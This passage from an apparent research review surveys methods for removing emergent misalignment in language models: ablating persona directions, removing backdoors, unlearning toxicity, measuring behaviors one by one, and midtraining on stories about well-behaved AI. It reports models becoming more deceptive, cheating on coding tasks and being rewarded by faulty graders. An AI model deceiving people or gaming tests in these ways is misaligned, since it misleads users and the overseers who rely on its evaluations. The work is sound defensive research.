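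These edits all used the same method to turn directions of activity into weight changes, so a better method might succeed. NEEDLE's weight edits, by contrast, stopped most known backdoor triggers from working, perhaps because a trigger is a single added rule, while a persona is part of how the model represents anyone who writes.

Gentler measures during training are less reliable than complete removal. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes features linked to misalignment, which works for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returns if training continues. Nadaf reports that complete removal held up through a second pass. In another study that Nadaf cites, pushing a model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Li and colleagues saw a similar increase in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction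 cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. A developer therefore needs a direction that fits the model and data, and has to check that the correction hasn't increased misalignment.

### One disposition or several

All of this treats misalignment as a single property that a model has more or less of. If it is a collection of separate tendencies, one correction may not fix all of them.

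Toxic language gives a simple example of a disposition that needs its own method. In May 2026, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove it with a training objective built for hazardous knowledge. That objective, a variant of RMU with its random target direction, reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. Simple classifiers, trained to detect toxicity from internal activity, showed that its direction changes considerably from one layer to the next. Atil and colleagues therefore wrote a new objective for several layers:

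L_forget = Σᵢ (hᵢ · tᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the activity at layer i for the last token of a toxic text, and tᵢ is the direction of toxicity at that layer. The loss is zero when the activity has no component along any of these directions. This version, applied to nine layers, reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent in four models with seven or eight billion weights.

The comparison supports matching the method to the behavior, but the type of behavior may not be the only reason the second objective succeeded, since it also acts on more layers and aims at a measured direction instead of a random one. Even the better method left most of the toxicity in place. The knowledge objective also failed at its own task in one model. Atil and colleagues multiply a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge, so the product is zero whenever general knowledge is no better than guessing. On hazardous knowledge,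 Llama-3.1-8B's combined score fell from 0.29 before any correction to 0.00 afterward, so the method probably ruined the model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, put the objection to a broader test in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviors separately, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, the shift is

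Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behavior. A value of 1 means that every answer has become bad. If a model was deceptive in 60 percent of answers before and 77 percent after, the shift is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for three of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Flattery | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
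|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Gemma-4-31B's average score hardly changed, but the model became much more deceptive. The eight questions used in most earlier studies don't reveal such differences. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, and the largest difference was most often in deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to an average score of zero across the models on the eight questions, but still made discrimination worse.

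The objection is therefore right about measurement, but it doesn't refute a shared cause, because scores on the eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. Some common factor seems to determine how much a model changes, while the data and the model affect which behaviors change most. The features that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with this. The toxic persona feature mainly increased recommendations to break the law, and a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Weakening one feature could leave the other active.

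Domingues and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once, and Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain some of its bad answers. They studied how misalignment arises, not how to correct it. Until someone measures corrections in the same detail, a developer should check deception separately after any correction, because a good average score is weak evidence about deception.

### Changes to earlier training

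Corrections late in training have to work against what the model has already learned about how AI systems behave. Pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI that turns on people, and a model might learn to predict the same behavior from itself. Earlier work by Tice and colleagues suggested that training on documents about well-behaved AI could counter this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of this on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model.

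Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training for particular skills. The researchers made three versions of the model. They midtrained one on 230,000 invented documents in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well, and another on the same number in which the AI acts badly. The third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might mask the effect.

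On multiple-choice questions similar to the midtraining documents, the model trained on documents about good AI scored best and the one trained on documents about bad AI scored worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier work. On more realistic conversations, the top two models from that test mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. On all the tests unlike the midtraining data, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

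The documents taught the models which answer a well-behaved AI would choose in that kind of story, but this didn't become a general disposition. This was one experiment with one set of documents, and demonstrations of good behavior or starting earlier might work better. The experiment also didn't control for whether the models recognized tests, which reading about AI safety could make more likely. That might explain why even the documents about bad AI seemed to improve behavior in conversations.

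Retraining from the start is hard to justify for a disposition that arose during fine-tuning. As with an inferred trigger, the developer can go back to the last model saved before the misconduct appeared, correct the data and repeat the later stages. If the model learned to cheat because a faulty grader rewarded cheating, the developer needs to correct the grader. When the model will act with little supervision, this partial retraining is better than training on good examples because it removes the cause and doesn't depend on the developer finding every context in which the misconduct survives.

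The repeated run needs monitoring because some bad data may remain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before any misconduct appeared in tests. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related proposal to compare training data with known persona directions and flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. The same line of work found that invalid solutions to mathematics problems can make a model more malicious, so searching for offensive content would not be enough.

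Repeating pretraining becomes plausible when the model is too dangerous to use as it is, and either even the earliest saved model has the disposition or the developer can't establish which saved models are trustworthy. There would also need to be a reason to expect a better result from the new run. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code causes misalignment even in a model that has only been pretrained, so a new model pretrained on similar text would probably be just as susceptible. Nadaf suggests changing the pretraining data so that an author's recklessness on one subject no longer predicts recklessness on others, but has not tested this.
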